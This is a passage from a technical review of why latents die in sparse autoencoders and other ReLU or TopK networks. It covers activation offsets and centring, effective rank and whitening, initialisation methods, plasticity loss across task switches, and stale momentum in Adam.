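The calculation applies to any ReLU layer with random initial weights, not only to SAEs. Norton trained agents on top of random encoders, and the first trained layer in those agents, like an SAE, cannot change its inputs.

Pong has a bright background, and only about 6% of the pixel values vary much between screens. The background gives the input a constant offset, which a random encoder passes on to the next layer more or less unchanged. With ordinary screens, the first trained layer received inputs with an offset between 23 and 33. Subtracting the average screen lowered the offset to between 0.69 and 0.76 and raised the number of live units from 3–6 out of 64 to 59–63. The agents trained this way reached a score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none of the agents trained on ordinary screens reached it in 50 million.

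Subtracting the average screen also changes the encoder's input, so in another experiment Norton left the screens unchanged and added a fixed vector to the encoder's output. When the vector lowered the offset, 56 to 63 units stayed alive, compared with only 2 or 3 when it raised the offset. Breakout gave a similar result. By his 0.01 rule, the median number of live units fell from 16 with the original encoders to between 0 and 2 when he raised the offset to targets between 5 and 16. Centring the Breakout screens raised the median to 27 but did not clearly improve the average score.

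In the agents, each change to the offset also changed the overall size of the layer's inputs, so these experiments cannot fully separate the two effects. Most comparisons also used only one run per encoder in each setting. Still, the effect in Pong was very large, and the number of live units changed in the expected direction whether Norton raised or lowered the offset. It is less clear whether centring helps when tasks keep changing, because Lyle and colleagues found it did little against dead units in continual learning.

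When Norton also trained the encoder, most of the offset disappeared without any centring. In Pong the offset fell from between 24 and 34 to about 0.4. The number of live units first dropped to between 16 and 23, then rose to 63 or 64. He did not test whether the falling offset caused the recovery. Training an SAE cannot reduce the offset in this way, because it does not change the model that supplies the SAE's inputs.

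Norton also trained ReLU SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, whose activations had an offset of 0.904. He raised the offset by moving every activation along the direction of the mean, while keeping the overall size of the inputs fixed. After 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, the median share of dead latents was:

| Offset | Dead after training |
|---|---|
| Mean removed | 0.0% |
| Unaltered (0.904) | 0.2% |
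| Twice the unaltered offset | 22.8% |
| Four times | 83.7% |
| Eight times | 99.1% |

When the offset is eight times its unaltered size, γ is about 7.2, and the ReLU formula predicts that only about a quarter of latents start out dead. The other dead latents must have died later. Norton found that most of the latents that ended up dead were alive at the start, and that most of these died within the first 50 steps. A large offset can therefore also kill latents during training, which the formulas do not cover. At a learning rate of 0.003, 40.7% of latents ended up dead even with the unaltered activations, and removing the mean cut this to 0.5%.

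Because he kept the inputs the same size, a larger offset left less variation for the SAE to reconstruct, which made the sparsity penalty relatively stronger. The share of dead latents still rose overall with the offset when he matched the penalty to the remaining variation or removed it, although in both cases it dipped slightly between some offset levels. Without the penalty, many latents died even at the unaltered offset, and he could not explain why. These SAEs were trained on one layer of one model and used none of the usual remedies for dead latents.

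### Activations that vary in too few directions

Centring the activations by removing their mean can still leave many latents dead. On Evo1, centring cut the share of latents dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activations vary almost entirely along a few directions, with four of their 4,096 principal components accounting for 99% of the variance.

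Effective rank measures this kind of concentration. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of the centred activations, which are proportional to the standard deviation along each principal component. Dividing each by their sum gives fractions fₖ, and

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ fₖ ln fₖ)

If the activations vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank is 100. The more uneven the variation, the lower the effective rank.

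In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the effective rank of activations from several language models. Attention layers move information between tokens and add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. The attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. The rank is low partly because the matrix that combines the outputs of a layer's attention heads further compresses them into fewer directions.

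They then trained TopK SAEs on both kinds of activation from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions. With 32,768 latents, the shares of dead latents were:

| Activations | Effective rank | Dead at k = 32 | Dead at k = 64 | Dead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
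| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.12% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.26% | 0.09% | 0.09% |

The attention outputs always had far more dead latents than the residual stream of the same layer. But effective rank cannot fully explain how many latents die. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet at k = 32, 45.7% of latents were dead in layer 15 and only 0.26% in layer 23. A difference in offset might explain this. Wang and colleagues centred the activations when they measured the rank, but their encoders subtract no mean and start with zero biases. They do not report the offset of either layer.

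They say the causal mechanism is unresolved and suggest it may lie in the optimisation or in competition between latents. Simon and colleagues provide evidence for competition in extreme cases. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and wᵢ is the encoder weight vector of latent i, the variance of that latent's pre-activation is wᵢᵀΣwᵢ. When a few directions carry nearly all the variance, latents aligned with them have much larger pre-activations and take most of the top k places. On Evo1, the median pre-activation variance of the live latents was 2.9 times that of the dead ones.

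To test this, Simon and colleagues gradually evened out the variance of Evo1's activations across directions. The share of dead latents fell steadily from 73% and reached zero well before the variances were equal. This is good evidence that uneven variance causes dead latents at the start of training on Evo1. It doesn't establish the same for Llama's attention outputs, which still vary in thousands of directions.

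### Keeping latents alive from the start

When the offset is large, the simplest remedy is to start c at the centre of the data, which removes the shift from every pre-activation without adding computation during training. In tests by Simon and colleagues, this centring reduced the share of latents that started out dead from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from nearly all to below 5% on AlphaFold3. On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without centring, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring. Centring also recovered more known biological concepts. It changed little on GPT-2, where few latents were dead after training anyway.

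This works only if the encoder subtracts c from its input. In SAEs that use c only in the decoder, the mean has to be subtracted from the data itself.

The arithmetic mean can be a poor estimate of the centre. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens whose activations had very large norms pulled it away from typical activations. A few extreme values hardly affect the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. On one layer of the language model ModernBERT, 55% of latents were dead at the start without centring, 89% after centring on the arithmetic mean, and none after centring on the geometric median. Simon and colleagues estimated the geometric median from only 500 tokens. Gao and colleagues also start c there.

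Layer normalisation does not replace subtracting the mean over the data. It subtracts the average of each activation's own components and rescales the result, so most of a pattern shared by all activations remains. On ESM3 it reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE recovered fewer biological concepts than one without it. In Norton's image classifiers, applying it to the encoder's outputs helped in only one of two settings, whereas subtracting the mean over the data helped in both.

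Another approach gives each latent its own starting bias. In a recipe from January 2025, Anthropic runs a sample of data through the untrained SAE and sets each encoder bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. With a million latents, each fires on 1% of inputs, and about 10,000 fire on an average input. A latent with a large negative shift gets a large positive bias, which cancels the shift from the offset even though c starts at zero. The team considered this step important for avoiding dead latents but had not extensively tested each part of the recipe.

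Whitening is the most thorough remedy for activations that vary in too few directions. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) describes it as a standard step in older work on sparse coding that SAE researchers have largely neglected. Whitening multiplies each centred activation by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so that the data vary equally in every direction. In tests by Simon and colleagues, it left no latents dead at the start of training on any model. Rescaling each component separately helps less because it leaves the correlations between components in place. On Evo1, it reduced the share of dead latents only from 73% to 49%.

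Whitening also changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct. The loss now weights errors in a direction with very little variance as heavily as errors in a direction that had 1,000 times more. This could help if the model uses the low-variance directions, but it could also waste latents on noise.

Active Subspace Initialization, which Wang and colleagues propose, leaves the data and the loss unchanged. It works as follows:

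1. Centre a sample of activations and find their principal components.
2. Keep the leading ones, 768 out of 4,096 by default, as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Draw random decoder directions and project each onto the space these components span, by multiplying it by VVᵀ.
4. Start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

Every latent then starts in a direction in which the data vary substantially. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made training worse, so the choice of directions matters. The numbers of dead latents among 32,768, in SAEs trained on attention outputs with k = 50, were:

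| Model and layer | Standard start | AuxK | Active Subspace Initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 |

The method left more dead latents than AuxK on three of the five layers, but had the lowest reconstruction error on all five. Wang and colleagues suggest that so many latents stayed dead on layer 7 because its effective rank is lower and they used the same number of components for every layer. In an SAE with about a million latents, they reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% by combining the new starting weights with SparseAdam, an optimiser that avoids stale momentum. The new starting weights alone still left many latents dead.

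Active Subspace Initialization brought little benefit on the residual stream of layer 15, where the activations already vary in most directions. It also failed when training began with many active latents per input and gradually reduced the number, because the latents drifted out of the chosen subspace. Anthropic's recipe also starts with many active latents, so the two methods may not combine well. On Evo1, Simon and colleagues got few dead latents only by keeping one or two components, which initially confines the whole dictionary to a line or a plane.

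Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose also helps. Each latent then detects the same direction that it writes, so its output is a reasonable estimate from the first step. If the two directions were unrelated, the output would mostly add error, and training would push it down. Gao and colleagues use this start but let the two sets of weights diverge afterwards. In their tests on a GPT-2 SAE with 2 million latents, this start and AuxK were the two changes that most reduced the number of dead latents. It cannot fix a large offset, because the formulas assume only that the encoder rows point in random directions, and they still do.

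Researchers still combine these steps in different ways. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) start with matching encoder and decoder directions but both biases at zero. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) starts the decoder bias at the mean of the data but draws the decoder directions at random.

### What to measure before training

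Both geometric causes can be checked on a sample of activations before training any SAE. The first step is to normalise each activation to the same length. Multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents rank highest on it, but differences in length inflate the measured spread and make γ look too small. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, normalising raised γ by a median factor of 5.3. Without normalising, the layers with larger measured offsets tended to have fewer dead latents. Norton didn't normalise when measuring the offset of GPT-2, so his value of 0.904 is not directly comparable with the figures from Simon and colleagues.

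The first thing to measure is γ. No general threshold separates safe values from dangerous ones, but with C = 4.26 the ReLU formula gives 1% of latents dead at γ = 1.8 and 5% at γ = 2.6. These latents recover most slowly. Centring takes so little work that it makes sense even when γ is lower. In an existing dictionary, a high γ together with an uncentred encoder suggests that many of the dead latents never fired.

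The other measurement is the effective rank after centring. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when it is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. They calculate the fractions fₖ from variances, whereas Wang and colleagues use singular values. Variances are the squares of standard deviations, so using them makes the variation look more concentrated and gives a lower effective rank. The 2% threshold applies only to the version based on variances.

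Even then it is only a warning sign. Of the worst layers that Simon and colleagues list for each of their 19 models, eight fall below 2%. Centring alone left between 21% and 73% of latents dead at the start on five of these eight layers, but under 3% on the other three. It is therefore worth centring an untrained SAE, running 100,000 activations through it and counting the latents that never fire before changing the loss by whitening.

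## Why units die when the task keeps changing

A fixed offset can leave units dead before training starts. Plasticity researchers mostly study units that instead learn one task well and die after the task changes. An SAE trained on a fixed stream of activations never goes through such a change, so many of their explanations do not apply to it directly. Some still do, including the explanation of why dead units stay dead. Targets with a large mean may also be a problem for SAEs.

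### The push after a task switch

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* followed unit death step by step in 2024. The researchers trained a small network to memorise random labels for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then reshuffled the labels and carried on training. The network was now confidently wrong about most images. What happened next had four steps:

1. The loss fell fastest if the scores for the old labels fell.
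2. Training could lower those scores by shrinking either the output weights or the outputs of the hidden units. It mostly shrank the outputs.
3. A ReLU already outputs zero where its pre-activation is negative, so shrinking its output means lowering its positive pre-activations. In many units, the gradient lowered the pre-activation on every training image at once.
4. Adam, the optimiser, scales each step by a running estimate of how large the gradients are. After a long spell of small gradients the estimate was far too low, so the first steps after the switch were huge. Some units went negative on every image within a handful of steps.

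Clearing Adam's running averages at the switch roughly halved the number of dead units. The size of each change also mattered. In another experiment, which kept the total amount of change the same, the network learned almost as well as before when 1% of the labels were replaced at a time, but its learning declined quickly at 10%.

The first three steps occur only when a network fits its old targets well and then receives different ones. This does not happen in an SAE, whose target is its own input, taken from a frozen model. The fourth step requires only a sudden rise in the gradients, and a related problem does affect SAEs, namely stale momentum.

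The same task switches push other units the opposite way, until their pre-activations are positive on every input. A ReLU in that state is linear. If every unit in a network becomes linear, the gradients for different inputs span no more directions than the inputs themselves, which limits what further training can change. The equivalent in an SAE is a latent that fires on every input. A large offset produces such latents at the start of training, without any task switch.

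### Targets with a large mean

The same paper found that training on targets with a large mean can impair later learning, a problem that may also affect SAEs. The researchers trained networks to predict random numbers plus a constant of 0, 8, 16 or 32, and then trained them on new numbers. The larger the first constant, the worse the networks did on the second task, even when the new numbers had the same constant. Larger targets with a mean of zero did not have this effect.

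The output layer's bias could have supplied the constant, but training made little use of it. Instead, the hidden units jointly produced the constant along a single direction, in which their outputs were far larger than in any other. The largest singular value of the hidden outputs rose from about 10³ when the targets had a mean of zero to about 10⁸ when the mean was 100.

An SAE trained on uncentred activations has a target with a large mean from the first step. The vector c could supply that mean, but Simon and colleagues found that it does so only very slowly when the mean is large. Starting c at the centre of the data removes the mean from both the target and the encoder's input.

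### Weights, rank and curvature

Weights tend to grow during training. In a network with normalisation layers, this growth slows learning, because normalisation makes the output depend on the direction of the weights and not their length. A step of a given size turns a long weight vector less than a short one. In *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define an effective learning rate, which for steps of fixed length is η/‖θ‖, where η is the learning rate and θ the weights. They trained a network on 500 successive sets of random labels, and it got worse at learning them as its weights grew. When they rescaled the weights to their original length after each set, it kept learning as well as a new network.

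Many SAE recipes already do something similar by keeping the decoder directions at length one. The encoder weights can still grow, which can lower the effective learning rate. This may do no harm over a single training run, since people often lower the learning rate on purpose, but it becomes a problem when training has to continue on something new.

Loss of rank is also less of a threat to SAEs. Joudaki and colleagues argue that training on one task compresses a network's features into a few directions, which helps it generalise on that task but leaves it less able to learn the next. A classifier with ten classes can still work with so few directions, but an SAE has to rebuild activations that may vary in thousands, so its error would rise if its outputs collapsed into a few. Where SAEs do have a rank problem, as on attention outputs, it comes from the model being studied.

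Lewandowski and colleagues attribute loss of plasticity to a loss of curvature. The loss surface becomes flat in most directions, so the gradient gives little guidance. Their explanation concerns how well the weights left by old tasks suit a new one, whereas an ordinary SAE run has no new objective. Even in continual learning, treating curvature may not be the best remedy. In *Disentangling the Causes*, an optimiser that takes curvature into account did not consistently beat layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights.

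### Traps that gradient descent cannot leave

These accounts explain how a network gets into a bad state, while Joudaki and colleagues (2025) ask why it stays there. They describe two kinds of region in weight space where the gradient always points along the region and never out of it.

The first trap contains frozen units, the dead units described earlier. Their incoming weights stay fixed while they are silent, so only a change in their inputs can revive them. In an SAE, that change can come only from c. Once c has settled, gradient descent alone cannot revive a latent whose pre-activations are all negative. These units are therefore harder to revive when the stream is fixed.

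The second contains cloned units. Two units with the same incoming and outgoing weights give the same output and receive the same error signal, so every update changes them equally and they remain copies. The theorem also covers some groups of units whose individual weights differ, provided certain sums of weights match. It holds for gradient descent with momentum and for Adam, if the optimiser starts afresh when the units become copies. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, can break some of these symmetries.

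Joudaki and colleagues tested this by training a network, widening it with copies of its own units and training it further. With ordinary optimisers, the wide network behaved like the narrow one. In simple networks, a single step with random noise about 1% the size of the gradient was enough to start separating the copies. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also separated them. In vision transformers, the copies separated but did not move far apart.

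In an SAE, cloned units would be duplicate latents with the same encoder weights, bias and decoder direction. The theorem's looser condition reduces to exact copies here because an SAE's inputs and outputs are all distinct. By the gradients given earlier, two such latents would always receive the same update under ReLU. The L1 penalty would not favor removing the duplicate either, because it is the same for one latent as for two that each output half as much. Under TopK, however, the copies use up two of the k places, and when only one place is left, the tie-break selects one of them. Only that one receives a gradient, so they begin to differ.

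Random starting weights almost never produce exact copies, so this problem is unlikely to explain the near-duplicates in a trained dictionary. It is still a reason not to give two dead latents identical new weights.

### Four stages from a task switch to slow learning

In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026) give the most detailed account of how repeated task switches kill units. They divide the process into four stages and test the last three by intervening on each.

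**Stage 1: learning one task prepares a downward push.** Suppose a unit fires on a photograph labelled "cat", and training has given it a positive output weight towards "cat". If the next task gives the photograph another label, the loss falls when the "cat" score falls, so the gradient lowers the unit on just those inputs that activate it. Let κ measure how closely the output weights match the old labels. For random labels and a network that had learned them confidently, Nakatsuka and Kubo derive

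expected push on unit i ∝ κ Σₓ (μ · x + 1) σ′(pᵢ) σ(pᵢ)

where μ is the average input to the layer and the sum runs over the inputs. For a ReLU, σ′(p)σ(p) is p when p is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs are never negative, as with raw pixels or the outputs of other ReLUs, every term is zero or positive. The push is then always downwards, and κ recovers with each task the network learns.

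In small networks trained on MNIST, between 82% and 100% of live units moved down in the 200 updates after a task switch. For every activation function except leaky ReLU, the formula gave the right direction for at least 90% of units, but only 13% to 60% of the size of the movement.

**Stage 2: the push reaches the average pre-activation.** The average is mᵢ = wᵢ · μ + bᵢ, so it can change in three ways:

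Δmᵢ = Δwᵢ · μ + wᵢ · Δμ + Δbᵢ

A unit can die because its weights change, because its average input μ changes as earlier layers learn, or because its bias changes. Centring the input makes μ zero, which removes the first cause, but the bias can still fall.

**In stage 3, pre-activations sink far below zero.** The effect of this depth depends on the activation function. ELU levels off gradually below zero, so its slope shrinks as the pre-activation falls, whereas ReLU's slope is already zero just below the threshold. When Nakatsuka and Kubo stopped the weights of an ELU network from growing, its accuracy late in a sequence of random-label tasks was 86%, compared with 10% when the weights could grow. The same constraint did not help a ReLU network, which stayed at 11%.

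**Stage 4: the unit loses its slope and stops learning.** To test this, Nakatsuka and Kubo changed the slopes in a network without changing its outputs. Let p⁰ be a unit's pre-activation in a worn network, and let o be the difference between p⁰ and its pre-activation in an earlier, healthy version. They replaced the unit's output with

σ(p⁰) + σ(p + o) − σ(p⁰ + o)

At the moment of the swap, p equals p⁰, so the last two terms cancel and the output is unchanged. But its slope is now σ′(p⁰ + o), the slope in the healthy network. In the reverse experiment, they gave a healthy network the slopes of a worn one. The table shows the change in accuracy on the next task, in percentage points. They measured accuracy on each batch before training on it, so this accuracy reflects how fast the network learned.

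| Tasks | Healthy slopes in a worn network | Worn slopes in a healthy network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, random labels, ELU | +46.7 | −67.9 |
| MNIST, random labels, ELU | +76.0 | −25.9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, real labels, ReLU | +21.3 | −6.0 |
| Continual ImageNet | +15.7 | −21.2 |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels | −3.4 | −12.5 |

In the first three settings, raising the learning rate to match the larger gradients did not reproduce the benefit. This is strong evidence that lost slopes slow learning, since the two networks start with the same weights and predictions. Healthy slopes did not help in the setting in the last row.

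Continual ImageNet is the most realistic of these tests. In each of its 500 tasks, the network learns to tell two kinds of photograph apart. At a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy fell from 81.8% on tasks 11 to 60 to 54.9% on tasks 451 to 500. By the end, 90% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead, and the network scored 28.2 points below a new network trained on the same tasks. Restoring the early slopes recovered about 55% of the lost accuracy.

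Nakatsuka and Kubo tested this account mainly on small networks without normalisation layers, and only with Adam. On the CIFAR-100 tasks, blocking both the weight path and the bias path made the network 6 to 12 points worse than leaving it alone. Networks with batch normalisation also lost plasticity, and blocking the paths did not prevent it.

For an SAE, the fourth stage holds as it stands, because a latent without slope cannot learn. The first does not, since no old target ever becomes wrong. The second has a close equivalent. An SAE latent's average pre-activation is wᵢ · (μ − c) + bᵢ, and μ is fixed, so to a first approximation

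Δmᵢ = Δwᵢ · (μ − c) − wᵢ · Δc + Δbᵢ

With c at the mean, only the bias term is left. The L1 penalty pushes the bias down whenever the latent fires, but the reconstruction error pushes it back up if the latent is useful. On a fixed stream these two effects can balance, but each task switch would upset the balance.

### Dead units without loss of plasticity

Nakatsuka and Kubo also found that the number of dead units is a poor guide to how much plasticity a network has lost. The last column compares each network with a new one trained on the same late tasks:

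| Setting | Dead units at the end | Compared with a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Continual ImageNet, learning rate 0.001 | 90.0% of last hidden layer | 28.2 points worse |
| The same, with a cap on the spread of pre-activations | 71.3% of last hidden layer | 6.8 points worse |
| Continual ImageNet, learning rate 0.0001 | 48.6% of last hidden layer | 4.1 points better |
| MNIST with shuffled pixels, with a cap on weights | 91.3% of first hidden layer | 3.4 points better |

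The third network still learned new tasks better than a fresh network, even though nearly half the units in its last hidden layer had died. Its low learning rate held its average accuracy to 75%, so it was not the best network overall.

Removing dead units does not always restore learning. On the CIFAR-100 tasks, ReDo cut the share of dead units from 33.6% to 0.2%, but accuracy rose only from 43% to 53%. Networks with an activation function that keeps its slope reached 66%. Units can also lose much of their slope without dying. In an ELU network with no dead units, longer training on each task cut the average slope from 0.65 to 0.27, and the network became slightly slower to start learning new tasks.

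In these networks, then, a dead unit may be spare capacity, which is harder to say of a dead latent in a dictionary.

### Two operations called centring

Centring prevents most deaths in SAEs with a large offset and in Pong agents with a frozen encoder. Lyle and colleagues report that centring has no noticeable effect on how well a network copes with silent units. Their result differs mainly because they tested a different operation.

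In layer normalisation, centring subtracts the average over all the units in a layer, separately for each input. The centring that helps SAEs subtracts the average over the data:

- Across units: pᵢ(x) − (1/H) Σₖ pₖ(x), for a layer of H units
- Over the data: wᵢ · (x − μ)

In a layer with random weights, the constant shifts wᵢ · μ are positive for about half of the units and negative for the rest, so their average across units is close to zero. The first operation subtracts only this average, so a unit with a large negative shift stays dead, whereas the second operation removes each unit's own shift.

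Lyle and colleagues' evidence came partly from a simulation in which pre-activations took random steps. The simulation had no input data and therefore no offset, so it could not have shown the benefit of removing one, which is the benefit that matters for SAEs. *Disentangling the Causes* found that most of the benefit of normalisation came from rescaling. This finding is harder to dismiss because the paper included batch normalisation, which subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs. But it measured how well the networks learned, not how many units died, and the result varied with the network and the data.

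Rescaling also helps by giving dead units a small gradient, which Adam can turn into a full-sized step. The gradient arises because layer normalisation divides all the pre-activations in a layer by a measure of their overall size, so a dead unit's pre-activation affects the outputs of the live ones. This may be why applying layer normalisation just before the ReLU in one of Norton's image classifiers kept 250 of 256 units alive, compared with 7 without it. A standard SAE has no layer normalisation between its encoder and its activation function.

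Nakatsuka and Kubo compare the two kinds of centring more directly. Their network with layer normalisation, which already centred across units, ended 17.8 points behind a new network on Continual ImageNet. When they also subtracted running averages over the data, the gap shrank to 1.3 points.

### Whether a task switch undoes centring

A second possible explanation is that an SAE's offset can be removed once, whereas each task switch creates a new downward push that can act through the bias. Nakatsuka and Kubo tested this on random labels for CIFAR-10 photographs, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers:

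| What they centred | Layer 1 dead after task 1 | Layer 2 dead after task 50 | Accuracy, tasks 31–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5% | 100% | 11.3% |
| Input only | 0% | 100% | 11.3% |
| Hidden layers only | 93.5% | 99% | 11.3% |
| Input and hidden layers | 0% | 0% | 98.7% |
| The same, with biases held down in size | 0% | 0% | 98.5% |

Nearly all the units in the first layer died during the first task, before any switch. Centring the pixels prevented this, so the offset problem seems to have caused these early deaths. The second layer still died when only the pixels were centred, because its inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative and so have a positive average. A deep network creates a new offset at every layer, and that offset moves as the earlier layers learn. An SAE has only one hidden layer, so it needs centring only once.

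Restricting the biases made no difference after 50 tasks but a large difference over 200. With centring alone, accuracy on the last 20 tasks fell to 63%, and the first layer's biases had drifted downwards. With the biases restricted as well, accuracy stayed at 99%. In a convolutional network, accuracy after 30 tasks was 50% with centring alone and 94% with both. Restricting the biases only after the damage had occurred had little effect.

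The bias explanation is therefore correct for long sequences of random labels, but not in every setting. On Continual ImageNet, centring worked just as well over 500 tasks without any restriction on the biases. This comparison is based on accuracy, because the paper reports that its interventions cut the share of dead units there "from 90.0% to 90.0%", which must be a misprint. Norton's Pong agents are also evidence against a strict version of the explanation. Their data and targets changed throughout training, yet subtracting one fixed average screen kept nearly all their units alive. Random labels may be a special case, because nothing learned on one task helps with the next.

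For an SAE on a fixed stream, both explanations support subtracting the mean over the data. Norton's results on GPT-2 suggest that the bias path does little harm once the mean is subtracted, at least in short runs, since almost no latents were dead after training.

### When an SAE's training does change

Some SAE recipes change the objective during training, for example with a sparsity schedule that raises the L1 penalty or reduces k. A higher penalty pushes down harder on every latent that fires, and a smaller k raises the value a latent must reach to be selected. Either change can silence latents that were useful under the earlier setting. The experiments with gradually changing labels suggest making these changes in small steps, but this needs testing on SAEs because sparsity penalties differ from labels.

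The other case is a dictionary carried over to a fine-tuned model or a later checkpoint. If the average activation moves from μ to μ′, every latent's average pre-activation changes by wᵢ · (μ′ − μ) before training resumes. Moving c by the same amount cancels this shift, and clearing Adam's running averages avoids oversized first steps. Some latents may remain inactive because the new model no longer has their features.

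## Why latents die while an autoencoder trains

A centred SAE can start with nearly every latent alive and still lose most of them during training. One reason is that gradient descent can't reverse an update that lowers a latent's pre-activations so far that it never fires, because the latent then receives no gradient. If an update instead raises the pre-activations too far, the latent fires more often and later gradients bring them back down. Large or inaccurate updates can therefore kill latents even when they raise pre-activations as often as they lower them.

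### Stale momentum

In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) identified a source of inaccurate updates that they called stale momentum. They trained image classifiers with one hidden TopK layer, starting with all units active and gradually lowering k to its final value. With Adam or the similar optimiser RMSProp, units kept dying long after k had settled. This did not happen with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows only the current gradient, as long as the learning rate was high enough.

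Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With the usual settings, and leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, each step is

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g
v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²
w ← w − αm/√v

where α is the learning rate. Suppose a latent has been firing in every batch with a steady gradient, so that m = g and v = g², and then stops. Its gradient is now zero, but m takes time to fade. After j silent steps, m has shrunk by a factor of 0.9ʲ and √v by only 0.9995ʲ, so the weight still moves by about 0.9005ʲα. That is 0.90α on the first silent step, 0.35α on the tenth and 0.005α on the fiftieth. In total, each weight travels about 9α after the latent has stopped firing.

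The weights of a latent that fires very rarely move further. After several thousand silent steps, both averages are close to zero. One new gradient g then makes m equal to 0.1g and √v equal to about 0.032g, so the step is 3.2α. This is the largest first step that *Adam* (2014) allows for a weight whose gradient was zero on every earlier step. If the latent then falls silent again, each weight moves another 29α as m decays. One active batch therefore moves each weight by 32α in total, about 90% of it while the latent is silent.

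Bricken and colleagues recorded the updates that units received, which helps to separate the drift during silence from the large steps when a unit wakes up:

| Optimiser | Moves silent units | Steps when a unit fires again | Units keep dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | No | Ordinary | No |
| SGD with momentum | Yes | Somewhat enlarged | No |
| RMSProp | No | Largest | Yes |
| Adam | Yes | Large | Yes |

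Units died under RMSProp even though it did not move silent units, and none died under SGD with momentum, which did move them. Adam's updates to silent units were also five to ten times smaller than its average update to live ones. Bricken and colleagues therefore concluded that the large steps do more harm than the drift.

The large steps occur after the denominator √v has faded during a latent's silence, because a new gradient then restores √v less than it restores m. They say instead that √v stays large during silence and makes new gradients explode, but a large denominator makes a step smaller. Later papers describe stale momentum as building up while a latent is silent, but in Adam both m and v shrink during that time.

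The effect also depends on the data. Adam and RMSProp killed units in classifiers trained on raw pixels, but not in those trained on features that another network had already extracted. An ordinary ReLU network trained on pixels with either optimiser lost up to 95% of its units, with little effect on accuracy, so the problem isn't limited to TopK.

### SparseAdam in a million-latent SAE

PyTorch's *SparseAdam* documentation describes a version of Adam that leaves a weight and its running averages unchanged whenever the weight's gradient is zero. A latent's weights therefore stop changing as soon as it stops firing. Judging from the arithmetic, SparseAdam should also mostly prevent the large steps, although Bricken and colleagues expected them to remain. Because v no longer decays while the latent is silent, the next update has a denominator of ordinary size. The average m is still out of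 date, so the first step after a long silence points largely in the old direction.

Wang and colleagues reduced dead latents in a million-latent SAE from 87% to below 1%, but only after adding SparseAdam to Active Subspace Initialization. The combination also gave the lowest reconstruction error of the methods they compared. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser, ending with 0.00004 for Adam and 0.00006 for SparseAdam, so a smaller learning rate cannot explain the result. The result shows that SparseAdam helps when the starting weights are already good, but not how much it would help with ordinary ones.

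This matters more in large dictionaries because the same number of activations is spread over more latents. Each batch held 4,096 tokens with 50 active latents per token, or 204,800 activations. With 32,768 latents, that averages about six activations per latent, so a typical latent receives a gradient in almost every batch. With a million latents, the average is one activation per latent every five batches, and many latents activate far less often than that. A larger batch should reduce the problem because it contains more activations.

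SparseAdam can prevent deaths but cannot revive a latent that never fires, because that latent's gradient is always zero. Using it also takes some programming, because PyTorch's version accepts only gradients in a sparse format, which ordinary layers do not produce.

### Steps that are too large for the number of inputs

Adam can also kill a latent that fires regularly. One step changes each weight by roughly α at most, and a pre-activation adds up the changes to all its weights:

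Δp = Σⱼ Δwⱼ xⱼ

For a single token, each weight's gradient is its input times a common factor, so all the changes push the pre-activation in the same direction. With d inputs of typical size 1, one step can move the pre-activation by about αd, compared with only about α√d if the changes had random signs and mostly cancelled.

In its January 2025 recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic scales activations to an average length of √d, so that inputs have a typical size of 1, and suggests a learning rate of 0.0002. With 4,096 inputs, one step can then move a pre-activation by up to about 0.8. This is large because pre-activations start with a typical size of about 1 if each latent's encoder weight vector has length one. The isolated gradient described above moves each weight by 32α in total, so it could shift a pre-activation by about 5 even at Wang and colleagues' lower learning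 rate of 0.00004.

The changes partly cancel over a batch of different tokens, but inputs with a large offset have the same sign on every token, so one step can lower a latent on the whole dataset. This may be why, in Norton's SAEs at four and eight times the normal offset, most of the latents that died did so within 50 steps. He did not test whether a large offset makes large steps more harmful.

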